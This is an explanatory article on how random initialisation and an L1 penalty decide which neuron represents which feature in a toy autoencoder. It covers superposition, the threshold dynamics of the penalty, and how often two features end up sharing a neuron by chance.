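# How Random Initialisation Decides Which Neuron Represents Which Feature in Sparse Networks

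## What does it mean for a neuron to represent a feature?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence written as a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, by gradient descent, to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on example data. After training, some neurons respond to a recognisable property of the input, although nobody specified in advance which neuron should respond to which property. Vision models, for example, contain neurons that detect curves.

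The architecture does not specify which neuron represents which feature. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights into and out of the layer and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. To reorder the neurons, replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. Because σ is the same for every neuron, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x), so Pᵀ cancels P and the output stays the same for every input, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same loss on any dataset. If training ends with neuron 3 responding to dogs and neuron 7 to aeroplanes, swapping the two gives a network that performs equally well.

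That leaves the random starting weights and the path training takes from them. If all neurons began with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same updates at every step, and the layer would behave as if it had a single neuron. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this problem to explain why starting weights are random. A seed is a number from which the computer generates all the random values of a training run, so two runs with seed 0 start alike and a run with seed 1 starts differently. If we swap the starting weights of neurons 3 and 7 and change nothing else, ordinary gradient descent produces the same network with the roles of those two neurons swapped.

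Random differences at initialisation may not survive training, though. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) gives a two-weight example with the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²). The two weights are interchangeable, and for any positive γ the loss is lowest where w₁ = w₂, so training erases any initial difference between them. Neurons specialise only if something in training enlarges their early differences.

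Random initialisation matters mainly because it can decide more than which neuron represents which feature. It can also decide whether each feature in a layer has its own neuron, or whether one neuron responds to both dogs and aeroplanes while another responds to nothing. Relabelling the neurons cannot turn one of these layers into the other, and the layer with the mixed neuron is much harder to understand by reading its neurons one at a time.

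### Features and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network could usefully represent, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". This is hard to make precise, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it gives a mixture like "cat plus car" the same standing as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure no chemist has named. The third, which they adopted tentatively and admitted is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron. This definition also makes it hard to study the role of chance, because it assumes that a wide enough network gives each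 feature its own neuron, and an unlucky initialisation may prevent that. Toy models avoid the difficulty because the experimenter decides what the features are and makes each one a coordinate of the input.

A neuron is one coordinate of a network's hidden layer, and it is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. The survey adds the causal condition that changing the activation should also push the network's output towards or away from blue-related content.

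A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the popularity of the idea to work by Olah and colleagues in 2017, who showed a neuron in a vision model that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. It is easy to misjudge whether features are unrelated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most strongly activate a randomly chosen direction in a layer look coherent about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron. The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron are therefore weak evidence for what it represents.

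### A network small enough to read

In a small enough network nobody has to guess. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, uses an autoencoder, meaning a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It has n inputs, one per feature, then m hidden neurons, then n outputs. A single matrix W, with n rows and m columns, serves for both steps. The hidden activations are h = Wᵀx and the output is

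ReLU(Wh) = ReLU(W Wᵀx),

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Using one matrix to write into the hidden layer and to read out of it goes by the name of weight tying. The report argues that tying costs little generality, since separate matrices would tend to grow alike during training anyway. The network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's sum), and each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1.

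That last choice makes the weights easy to interpret. When only feature i is present, the hidden layer equals row i of W. This row, W_i, is the encoding of feature i, and its k-th entry is the weight that connects the feature to neuron k. The j-th output is then ReLU(W_i · W_j). Perfect reconstruction requires every encoding to have length 1, so that each feature is recovered at full strength, and no two encodings to have a positive dot product, so that no feature produces a positive output for another. With two features and two neurons, W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1) satisfy both conditions.

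The design adapts an earlier model by Elhage and colleagues, who include a bias and write the encodings as columns of the matrix instead of rows. Their features also vary in strength between 0 and 1 and can occur together, which matters a good deal.

### When "which neuron?" has no answer

The toy autoencoder's output depends on W only through the dot products between encodings. Rotating all the encodings by the same angle preserves every dot product, so the rotated network has identical outputs. Elhage and colleagues make the same observation about their own model.

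Rotating the clean arrangement above by 45 degrees changes the encodings to roughly W_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and W_2 = (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 now responds positively to feature 1 and negatively to feature 2, and neuron 2 responds positively to both, so both neurons are polysemantic. Yet the encodings are still at right angles (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0) and still have length 1, and the network reconstructs its inputs as well as before. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system used to describe a layer. If nothing in the network or its training singles out the neuron axes, then which neuron represents feature 1 depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

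A layer has a privileged basis when something singles out the axes. This commonly happens in two ways, and the same two-feature example illustrates both.

An L1 penalty adds to the loss a term proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. When feature i is the input, this term is λ(|W_i1| + … + |W_im|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The encodings (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but the penalty is λ for the first and about 1.41λ for the second. The rotated network therefore has a higher loss, although it still reconstructs perfectly. During training, the penalty causes a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which the largest weight of an encoding grows until the others reach zero.

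A nonlinear function on the hidden neurons has a stronger effect. Suppose the hidden layer also applies a ReLU. The clean arrangement works as before. In the rotated one, feature 2 produces hidden activations of (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU sets the negative activation to zero, giving (0, 0.71), so the output is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1).

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain both kinds of layer. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, while the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results, has none. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis. They also warn that a privileged basis only encourages features to line up with neurons, and that features often don't.

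Even with the L1 penalty, some different networks remain equivalent. Reordering the neurons changes neither the dot products nor the penalty, and in the toy autoencoder, neither does flipping the sign of every weight on one neuron. The L1 penalty reduces the continuous range of equivalent networks to a finite set, so it is meaningful to ask which one a training run reaches, but the loss does not determine the answer.

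### Superposition

So far there have been as many neurons as features. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, so some of their encodings must overlap.

In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work out in full, two features share one hidden dimension with encodings 1 and −1. The hidden activation is x₁ − x₂. The network outputs feature 1 if this is positive and feature 2 if it is negative. The output is exact as long as at most one feature is present. When both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs neither. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping feature 1 and dropping feature 2 would give an error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error for any p below one half. For features present in one input out of a hundred, the error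 is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

The error that sharing causes is interference: reading out one feature also picks up another. In the notation of the toy autoencoder, the readout for feature i before the final ReLU is

W_i · h = x_i‖W_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (W_i · W_j).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A ReLU at the output removes the interference where it is negative and no signal is present, which is why encodings that point in opposite directions can share a dimension with little error.

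If real networks do use superposition, looking at individual neurons will miss many of their features. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and usually wider network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units. These units are called latents to distinguish them from the first network's neurons. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, the SAE computes latent activations z from the activations h, rebuilds h from z, and is trained to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty on z. An SAE eight times as wide as a layer of 1,000 neurons has 8,000 latents. One common design allows a fixed number of latents, typically between 32 and 150, to be active at once. A transcoder is built the same way, but it reads the input of a layer, usually an MLP block, and learns to reproduce that layer's output. The latents of both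 start out as interchangeable as neurons do, so the question of which unit gets which feature applies to them too.

### Too few neurons, or chance

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in encoding several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as the rotated pair has already shown. The essay adds a less obvious example, a network with four hidden neurons that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. The network uses x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to both numbers although the problem has only two dimensions. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic.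 Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic always depends on a prior list of features.

The older explanation for why features share neurons in a layer with a privileged basis is scarcity, meaning that there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) added chance as a second explanation, showing that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity. Both explanations may apply to the same network.

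The toy autoencoder with two features and two neurons is enough to show how chance can affect which neuron represents which feature. If feature 1 has the encoding (1, 0) and feature 2 has the encoding (−1, 0), neuron 1 represents both features and neuron 2 represents neither.

| Arrangement | W_1 | W_2 | Polysemantic neurons | W_1 · W_2 | L1 cost over both inputs | Output when both features are present |
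|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none | 0 | 2λ | (1, 1) |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | both | 0 | 2.83λ | (1, 1) |
| Shared | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | neuron 1 | −1 | 2λ | (0, 0) |

Definitions differ on whether the shared arrangement counts as superposition. It has no more features than dimensions, so it doesn't count if superposition requires more. But its encodings overlap, and both the formal condition in Elhage and colleagues and the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt would include it. Reserving "superposition" for layers with more features than dimensions avoids the confusion, since the shared arrangement is interesting only because a spare neuron was available.

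The L1 penalty rules out the rotated arrangement but does not distinguish the shared one from the clean one, because both reconstruct each single feature perfectly and incur the same penalty. They differ only on inputs that contain both features, and the toy autoencoder's training data include no such inputs. The arrangement a run ends in, shared or clean, therefore depends on its initial weights.

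## How does an L1 penalty give each feature to a single neuron?

With an L1 penalty, the toy autoencoder's loss is lowest when each encoding has a single nonzero weight. But the starting weights are random, so every feature begins with a weak connection to every neuron, and the penalty treats all m neurons alike. *Incidental polysemanticity*, which Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman, Trevor Chow and Rylan Schaeffer posted on an online forum in November 2023, explains how gradient descent gets from these starting weights to one neuron per feature. As long as the features interfere little with one another, each feature ends up on the neuron to which it had the largest starting weight in absolute value. The 2024 workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues also relies on gradient descent amplifying chance differences in the starting weights.

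### Three forces on the weights

When only feature i is present, the network outputs ‖W_i‖², the squared length of the encoding, where the correct value is 1, and ReLU(W_i · W_j) for every other feature j, where the correct value is 0. Adding up the squared errors and the penalty over the n training inputs, one per feature, gives the loss

L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁ ],

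where ‖W_i‖₁ = |W_i1| + … + |W_im| is the L1 norm of the encoding. Making each feature its own input coordinate is less restrictive than it looks. If the features were directions at right angles to each other instead, a fixed linear transformation of the weights would give the same training dynamics.

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the limit of very small steps, encoding i changes at the rate

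dW_i/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)W_j − λ sign(W_i),

where t is training time, roughly the number of steps, and sign(W_i) replaces each positive weight with 1 and each negative weight with −1. Differentiating the loss also puts a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. Dropping it, as *Incidental polysemanticity* does, only changes the units of t and λ.

The report calls the three terms forces. The first is the feature benefit, which comes from reconstructing feature i at full strength. While the encoding W_i is shorter than 1, this force scales up all its weights by the same factor, which lengthens the encoding without changing its direction. The second is interference, which pushes W_i away from every other encoding less than 90 degrees from it. The third is regularisation, the general name for a penalty's effect on training. It moves every nonzero weight towards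 zero at speed λ, whatever the weight's size.

### The threshold

Interference is the only force that connects different encodings. Without it, each encoding evolves as if the other features did not exist, and the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik| − λ.

This is the same as

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)(|W_ik| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²).

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Growth therefore outpaces the penalty for weights larger than the threshold θ, and weights smaller than θ shrink to zero.

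Suppose an encoding has four weights, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and λ = 0.05. The squared weights add up to 0.86, so 1 − ‖W_i‖² is 0.14 and the threshold θ is 0.05/0.14, or about 0.357. The largest weight grows at 0.14 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.034 per unit of time, and the others change at +0.020, +0.006 and −0.008. Only the smallest weight shrinks, because it is the only one below the threshold.

The threshold soon rises, though. The growing weights lengthen the encoding, which reduces 1 − ‖W_i‖². In the savings analogy, the interest rate falls as the accounts fill up. The fee stays at 0.05, so a weight now has to be larger to grow. The third weight falls below θ and starts to shrink before one unit of time has passed. Solving the equation numerically for the rest of training gives these values at the moments when a weight reaches zero:

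| Training time | Weights | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 9.5 | 0.77, 0.51, 0.26, 0 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.86, 0.43, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
| 29 | 0.97, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 |

At time 9.5 the second weight is slightly larger than it was at the start, but it is already below the threshold and shrinking. By time 16.5 it is down to 0.43, and by time 29 it has reached zero too.

It is no accident that the threshold keeps overtaking the next weight. The squared length of the encoding changes at the rate

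d‖W_i‖²/dt = 2[(1 − ‖W_i‖²)‖W_i‖² − λ‖W_i‖₁],

and it quickly settles near the value at which the two terms in the bracket balance. There, θ is approximately ‖W_i‖²/‖W_i‖₁. This ratio is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of the surviving weights. Some weight is therefore always below the threshold and shrinking, unless the survivors are all equal. Each time a weight disappears, the average moves up. The process stops when one weight is left, because the average of a single number is the number itself.

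A weight that reaches zero stays there, because the feature benefit is proportional to the weight and is too small near zero to overcome the penalty. No weight changes sign, so the starting weights decide both which neuron represents the feature and whether the feature makes that neuron's activation positive or negative. (Actual gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so a weight that has reached zero hops back and forth across it by a tiny distance.)

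### Why the largest starting weight wins

To compare two weights of the same encoding, subtract one rate from the other. The penalty takes λ from both, so it cancels, and the gap between them changes at the rate

d(|W_ik| − |W_il|)/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)(|W_ik| − |W_il|).

An encoding that starts shorter than 1 stays shorter than 1, so the factor in front is positive and the gap widens. All the gaps between nonzero weights in an encoding widen by the same factor. In the example, neighbouring weights start 0.1 apart. At time 9.5 they are all about 0.26 apart, and at time 16 the remaining two are 0.43 apart.

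Two weights therefore never swap places. The same fact follows from solving the equation directly. Until weight k reaches zero, its size is

|W_ik(t)| = g(t)(|W_ik(0)| − c(t)).

Here g is a growth factor and c is a cutoff, and both are the same for every weight of the encoding. They start at g(0) = 1 and c(0) = 0 and then rise. Training subtracts a common amount from all the starting weights, removes those that fall to zero, and enlarges what is left. In the example, the weights disappear in order of starting size, smallest first, as the cutoff reaches 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the largest weight remains.

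The one exception is when the two largest weights start at exactly the same size, because they stay equal and both survive, each at about 0.7. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have no chance of an exact tie, but near-ties occur and take longer to resolve. When two nearly equal weights remain, the gap between them grows at a rate of about 1.4λ, so a gap of a thousandth takes roughly 5/λ units of time to decide which one survives. By contrast, training on the two-weight loss in the first section erased any initial difference.

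The L1 penalty and the feature benefit are both necessary. The L1 penalty alone would shrink all the weights to zero. With λ = 0, the feature benefit stretches the encoding to length 1 without changing the proportions between its weights, so an encoding that starts spread over 1,000 neurons stays that way. A penalty on the squares of the weights would also preserve the proportions, because it pulls on each weight in proportion to the weight's size and so slows the growth of all the weights equally. The L1 penalty pulls on every nonzero weight with the same strength, which is enough to bring the small ones to zero.

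### How long it takes

The starting weights in the toy model are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. This scaling gives each encoding a starting length of roughly 1 for any m. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a typical weight is about 0.03. The penalty has to be small compared with these weights, or it would remove all of them at once.

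The number of surviving weights is hard to track directly, so *Incidental polysemanticity* uses the L1 norm as a proxy. If an encoding of length 1 has m′ nonzero weights of similar size, each has magnitude about 1/√m′, and these magnitudes add up to about √m′. The square of the L1 norm is therefore roughly the number of nonzero weights. The L1 norm is 10 for an encoding spread evenly over 100 neurons and 1 for an encoding concentrated on a single neuron.

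Adding up the rates of all the nonzero weights gives

d‖W_i‖₁/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)‖W_i‖₁ − λm′.

The length of the encoding changes slowly once it has settled near its balance, where 1 − ‖W_i‖² is about λ‖W_i‖₁/‖W_i‖². Putting this into the equation, and using the fact that the length is close to 1, leaves

d‖W_i‖₁/dt ≈ −λ(m′ − ‖W_i‖₁²).

If the survivors were all the same size, m′ would equal ‖W_i‖₁² and nothing would change, which is the case of an exact tie again. Random weights are unequal. For weights that start out normally distributed, m′ is about 1.6 times ‖W_i‖₁² at first and approaches twice ‖W_i‖₁² later, as long as many weights survive. The L1 norm therefore falls at a rate between about 0.6λ‖W_i‖₁² and λ‖W_i‖₁². A quantity that falls in proportion to its own square declines like one over time, so

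‖W_i‖₁ ≈ 1/(λt), up to a constant factor.

The L1 norm starts at order √m and stays near its starting value until t is about 1/(λ√m). It then falls as 1/(λt) and levels off near 1 when t is about 1/λ. The number of surviving weights starts at m, falls as 1/(λt)², and reaches one when t is of order 1/λ. The four-weight example fits this, since 1/λ is 20 and the last competitor disappears at time 29.

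The number of neurons therefore hardly affects how long the whole process takes. A wider layer has more weights to remove, but they are smaller, and most disappear early. Removing the last few weights takes most of the time.

The authors checked the prediction against a numerical simulation of one encoding with m = 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, leaving interference out. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.9/√m, or about 0.003. Setting the unknown constants to 1, they compared the predicted L1 norm and number of nonzero weights with the simulated values over the course of training. These settings give the following predictions:

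| Training time | Predicted L1 norm | Predicted number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 316 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

With the same settings, the competition starts quickly. At first ‖W_i‖² is about 0.81 and the threshold is about 0.00005, which is far below a typical weight, so more than 98% of the weights grow. Within a few units of time, the encoding has almost reached length 1 and the threshold has risen to about 0.004, which is above about four fifths of the weights. The encoding loses weights for nearly all of the remaining 100,000 units of time.

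### What the strength of the penalty changes

The main effect of λ is on speed. Halving it roughly doubles the time until one weight is left.

The L1 penalty also slightly reduces the final weight. A single remaining weight w stops changing when the feature benefit equals the penalty, which means (1 − w²)w = λ. For small λ, the solution is close to 1 − λ/2. In the four-weight example, the last weight settles at 0.974, so the network reconstructs the feature at a strength of 0.974², or about 0.95, instead of 1. In the simulation with λ = 0.00001, the loss of strength is negligible. Because (1 − w²)w is never larger than about 0.385, every weight shrinks to zero when λ is above that value, and the network no longer represents the feature.

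As long as a weight survives and interference is weak, λ does not affect which weight survives. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. Two runs with the same starting weights but different small values of λ eventually put the feature on the same neuron.

### When the penalty favours no neuron in particular

The derivation relies on the toy model's inputs being a finite set of separate features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) analyses a network whose inputs are points on a circle. Each hidden neuron has a ReLU and responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are evenly spaced. If the inputs are spread evenly over the whole circle, rotating all the preferred directions by the same angle does not change the average L1 penalty on the activations, because any increase for some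 inputs is offset by a decrease for others. With a finite number of evenly spaced inputs, the penalty can favour a discrete set of angles.

An L1 penalty may fail to assign particular neurons to a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the direction of an edge in an image.

The penalty is also a simplification, chosen because it makes the dynamics easy to calculate. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that such penalties are uncommon and are not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. A similar competition between weights may well occur without the penalty, and Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the hidden neurons can also cause features to share a neuron.

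### What happens with interference

Some parts of the argument so far are better supported than others. The threshold equation and the fact that weights never swap places follow exactly from the loss, given very small training steps and no interference. The timescale also requires assuming that the length of the encoding changes slowly and that the starting weights have a reasonable distribution. Separate working notes treat this part more formally, with guarantees described as strong. The paper has no comparable result for the three forces acting together, and its case for ignoring interference at the start is an informal estimate.

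The estimate compares the forces along the direction of W_i. At initialisation, the dot product of two encodings is random, with a standard deviation of order 1/√m. It is positive half the time, and interference acts only then. Each other encoding contributes interference of order 1/m on average, so n of them contribute interference of order n/m. The feature benefit is of order 1, so interference is the weaker force when there are many more neurons than features.

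With the starting scale used in the simulation, the feature benefit along W_i is about 0.15 and interference is about 0.33n/m, so the two are equal when there are roughly two neurons per feature. In a layer with exactly as many neurons as features, interference starts out about twice as strong as the feature benefit. *Incidental polysemanticity* therefore understates the width needed when it concludes that the feature benefit dominates as long as there are at least as many neurons as features. Treating the feature benefit as dominant is a good approximation only in layers several times wider than those with two neurons per feature.

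A second argument is that this early interference does not last. When two encodings have a positive dot product, interference pushes them apart. For that pair alone, the dot product shrinks at the rate (W_i · W_j)(‖W_i‖² + ‖W_j‖²). Since both lengths are of order 1, the overlap falls exponentially within a few units of time. The weights take far longer to separate, at least 1/(λ√m) units of time, which is more than 300 in the simulation. So most of the overlap should be gone before the penalty has removed many weights. This calculation leaves out the other encodings' effect on the pair, so it is not a proof.

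Even short-lived interference can change which neuron represents a feature, because it alters the feature's weights by different amounts, depending on the other features' random weights. If a feature's two largest weights are nearly equal, a small change early in training can reverse their order, and the dynamics then amplify the new order. The paper calls the largest starting weight the most likely winner, but not a certain one, and lists the probability that it stays the largest throughout training as an open question.

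Interference also returns late in training, when the encodings have few nonzero weights left. If two features have large weights of the same sign on the same neuron, each pushes the other's weight down, and a feature can lose its largest weight this way. Another part of the open question is how much this affects the outcome when one of the two weights is much larger.

One proposal is to study the limit in which λ approaches zero. Interference would then act much faster than the penalty, and it might be safe to assume that no two encodings ever have a positive dot product while the weights separate. That would simplify the later stages, but the winner would still depend on how the early interference had rearranged the weights.

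In full training runs, with all three forces acting, every weight ended at zero or close to 1 or −1. Interference therefore did not stop the penalty from concentrating each feature's encoding on a single neuron, at least in this model. Shi and colleagues are similarly cautious in their survey, regarding the mechanism as established in stylised settings. The evidence is weaker for the prediction of which neuron a feature ends up on, because the final weights would also be near 0 and ±1 if the feature's second-largest starting weight had survived instead of its largest.

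## How often do two features end up on the same neuron by chance?

It is hard to predict which neuron a feature will end up on, but easier to predict how many neurons will end up with two features. The starting weights all come from the same distribution, so each feature is equally likely to have its largest weight on any of the m neurons. Whichever neuron feature 1 favours, feature 2 has a 1 in m chance of favouring the same one. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a collision. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

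n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 256 features and 256 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we expect about 128 collisions. Three features on the same neuron count as three collisions. The birthday problem works the same way. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Doubling both the features and the neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs but halves each pair's chance of colliding, so the layer has about twice as many collisions.

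In half of all collisions, on average, the two weights have the same sign, and interference then drives at least one of the features off the neuron.

### Benign and malign collisions

Suppose features i and j have large weights a and b on neuron k, and every other neuron has a nonzero weight for at most one of the two features. The dot product of their encodings is then ab, and the interference force on W_i is −ReLU(ab)W_j.

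If the signs differ, ab is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. This is a benign collision, in which neither feature affects the other and their weights can grow towards 1 and −1 on the same neuron.

If the signs agree, the collision is malign. When both weights are positive, for example, interference shrinks a at speed ab² and b at speed a²b. The smaller weight therefore shrinks faster, and the gap between them widens at the rate ab(a − b). As the smaller weight approaches zero, so does the rate at which interference shrinks the larger one.

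For example, let W_1 = (0.9, 0.3, 0) and W_2 = (0.7, 0, 0.5), with λ = 0.05. At first, both weights on neuron 1 fall, at rates of 0.40 and 0.44. Feature 1's weight drops to about 0.78 and then recovers, while feature 2's weight reaches zero in fewer than five units of time. Feature 2 ends up on neuron 3 rather than disappearing, because shortening its encoding increases the feature benefit for its remaining weight.

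The feature with the larger weight on a neuron can also be the one that leaves it. If the weights start at W_1 = (0.8, 0.5, 0) and W_2 = (0.7, 0, 0.6), feature 1 again has the larger weight on neuron 1. But while interference holds that weight down, feature 1's weight on neuron 2 overtakes it. Feature 1 ends up on neuron 2, feature 2 ends up on neuron 3, and neuron 1 represents nothing.

A neuron can represent at most two features in this model, because among any three features on the same neuron, at least two have weights of the same sign. The encodings of those two features have a positive dot product, so they repel each other.

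### The count and the experiment

If half of the collisions are benign, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is n(n − 1)/(4m), or approximately n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 6% |
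| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.8% |

The expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. At that size, the chance of at least one is still roughly 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take more than 300,000 neurons.

Preventing features from sharing neurons by chance takes many more neurons than preventing sharing caused by scarcity. If features share only because neurons are scarce, one neuron per feature is enough. To avoid chance collisions, the number of neurons must grow in proportion to the square of the number of features. A layer with a million features would need about 250 billion neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one.

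When the toy autoencoder was trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as the formula predicts, and the constant 1/4 was fairly accurate. The experiment did not test the predicted growth with the square of n, because the number of features stayed at 256.

It is a little surprising that the constant stays accurate in narrow layers, because the formula counts pairs of features, and with as many neurons as features, many neurons are the favourite of three or more. Counting neurons instead, only about 40 of the 256 are the initial favourite of at least one feature with a positive weight and at least one with a negative weight, compared with the 64 the formula predicts.

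The features that lose malign collisions can account for the difference. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so the layer has 2m places. Suppose that every feature eventually finds a place of its own and that the places it could take are equally likely. A given neuron then has both places filled with probability n/(2m) × (n − 1)/(2m − 1). Multiplying by m gives

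n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)),

which is 63.9 for n = m = 256. The losers move to other neurons at random, and some of them land opposite a feature that is already there. On this calculation, the layer ends up with about 64 neurons representing two features, 128 representing one and 64 representing none.

The calculation does not assume that a feature goes to the neuron with its largest starting weight. Any process that assigns features to free places at random gives the same count, even if early interference has thoroughly reordered the weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which starting weight determines a feature's neuron. It is good evidence that training does not steer features towards empty neurons, since that would have produced fewer polysemantic ones.

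### When both features are present

A benign collision adds no error only because each training input contains a single feature. In the shared arrangement, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (−1, 0), two features cancel when both are present at full strength, and the squared error is 2. A larger or better decoder could not recover them, because an input with neither feature produces the same hidden activations.

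If the strengths differ, the network outputs the difference for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one. With feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, both too low by 0.4, the strength of the weaker feature. If the features were on separate neurons, the network would output both strengths unchanged.

So if some training inputs contain both features, the separate arrangement has a lower loss, but training won't necessarily find it. *Incidental polysemanticity* does not work through this case, so the calculations below are derived from its equations.

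If feature 2 in the shared arrangement gains a small weight ε on the free neuron, its weights become W_2 = (−1, ε). When both features are present, the hidden activations are (0, ε) and the outputs are 0 and ε². The squared error falls from 2 to about 2 − 2ε², while the L1 penalty rises by λ|ε|. For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the error falls by 0.0002 and the penalty rises by 0.0005. The loss therefore rises even on this input, which the separate arrangement would handle better. Only a weight above about λ/2, here 0.025, lowers the loss on this input.

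The result does not depend on the details of the example. Flipping the sign of every weight on one neuron never changes the network's outputs, so the reconstruction error is the same for any set of weights on that neuron and for its negative. The gradient of this error must therefore be zero when the neuron's weights are all zero, whatever the training data. The L1 penalty, however, rises in proportion to the size of any new weight. Once all of a neuron's weights have reached zero, small gradient steps therefore cannot make them grow again, however often the two features appear together.

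The shared neuron itself can change. When both features appear together in training, the loss is lower if their weights differ slightly in size, because the network then recovers a little of the feature with the larger weight. The effect is small for pairs that rarely appear together. If the features appear together once for every hundred times each appears alone, the best difference between the weights is about 0.005.

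*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests separating the features after training by duplicating the polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same signal, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and continuing training. The aim is for each copy to take one of the features. In the toy autoencoder with single-feature inputs, this should work only about half the time. The two features have opposite signs and do not interfere, so each goes to the copy where the noise gave it the larger weight, and half the time that is the same copy. The procedure would have to be repeated for pairs that stayed together.

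### How rare is rare enough?

All of this assumes that training has already removed the competing weights. Earlier in training, features that appear together still have weights on other neurons, so they might avoid sharing a neuron. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would drop a lot if each feature occurred independently with some reasonable probability, and would probably drop to zero if the probabilities were high and training was long. The commenter wanted the model to have a setting for how often features co-occur.

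Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but thought it was fairly realistic. Most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, so he expected the winner-takes-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. He also agreed that it would be worth measuring.

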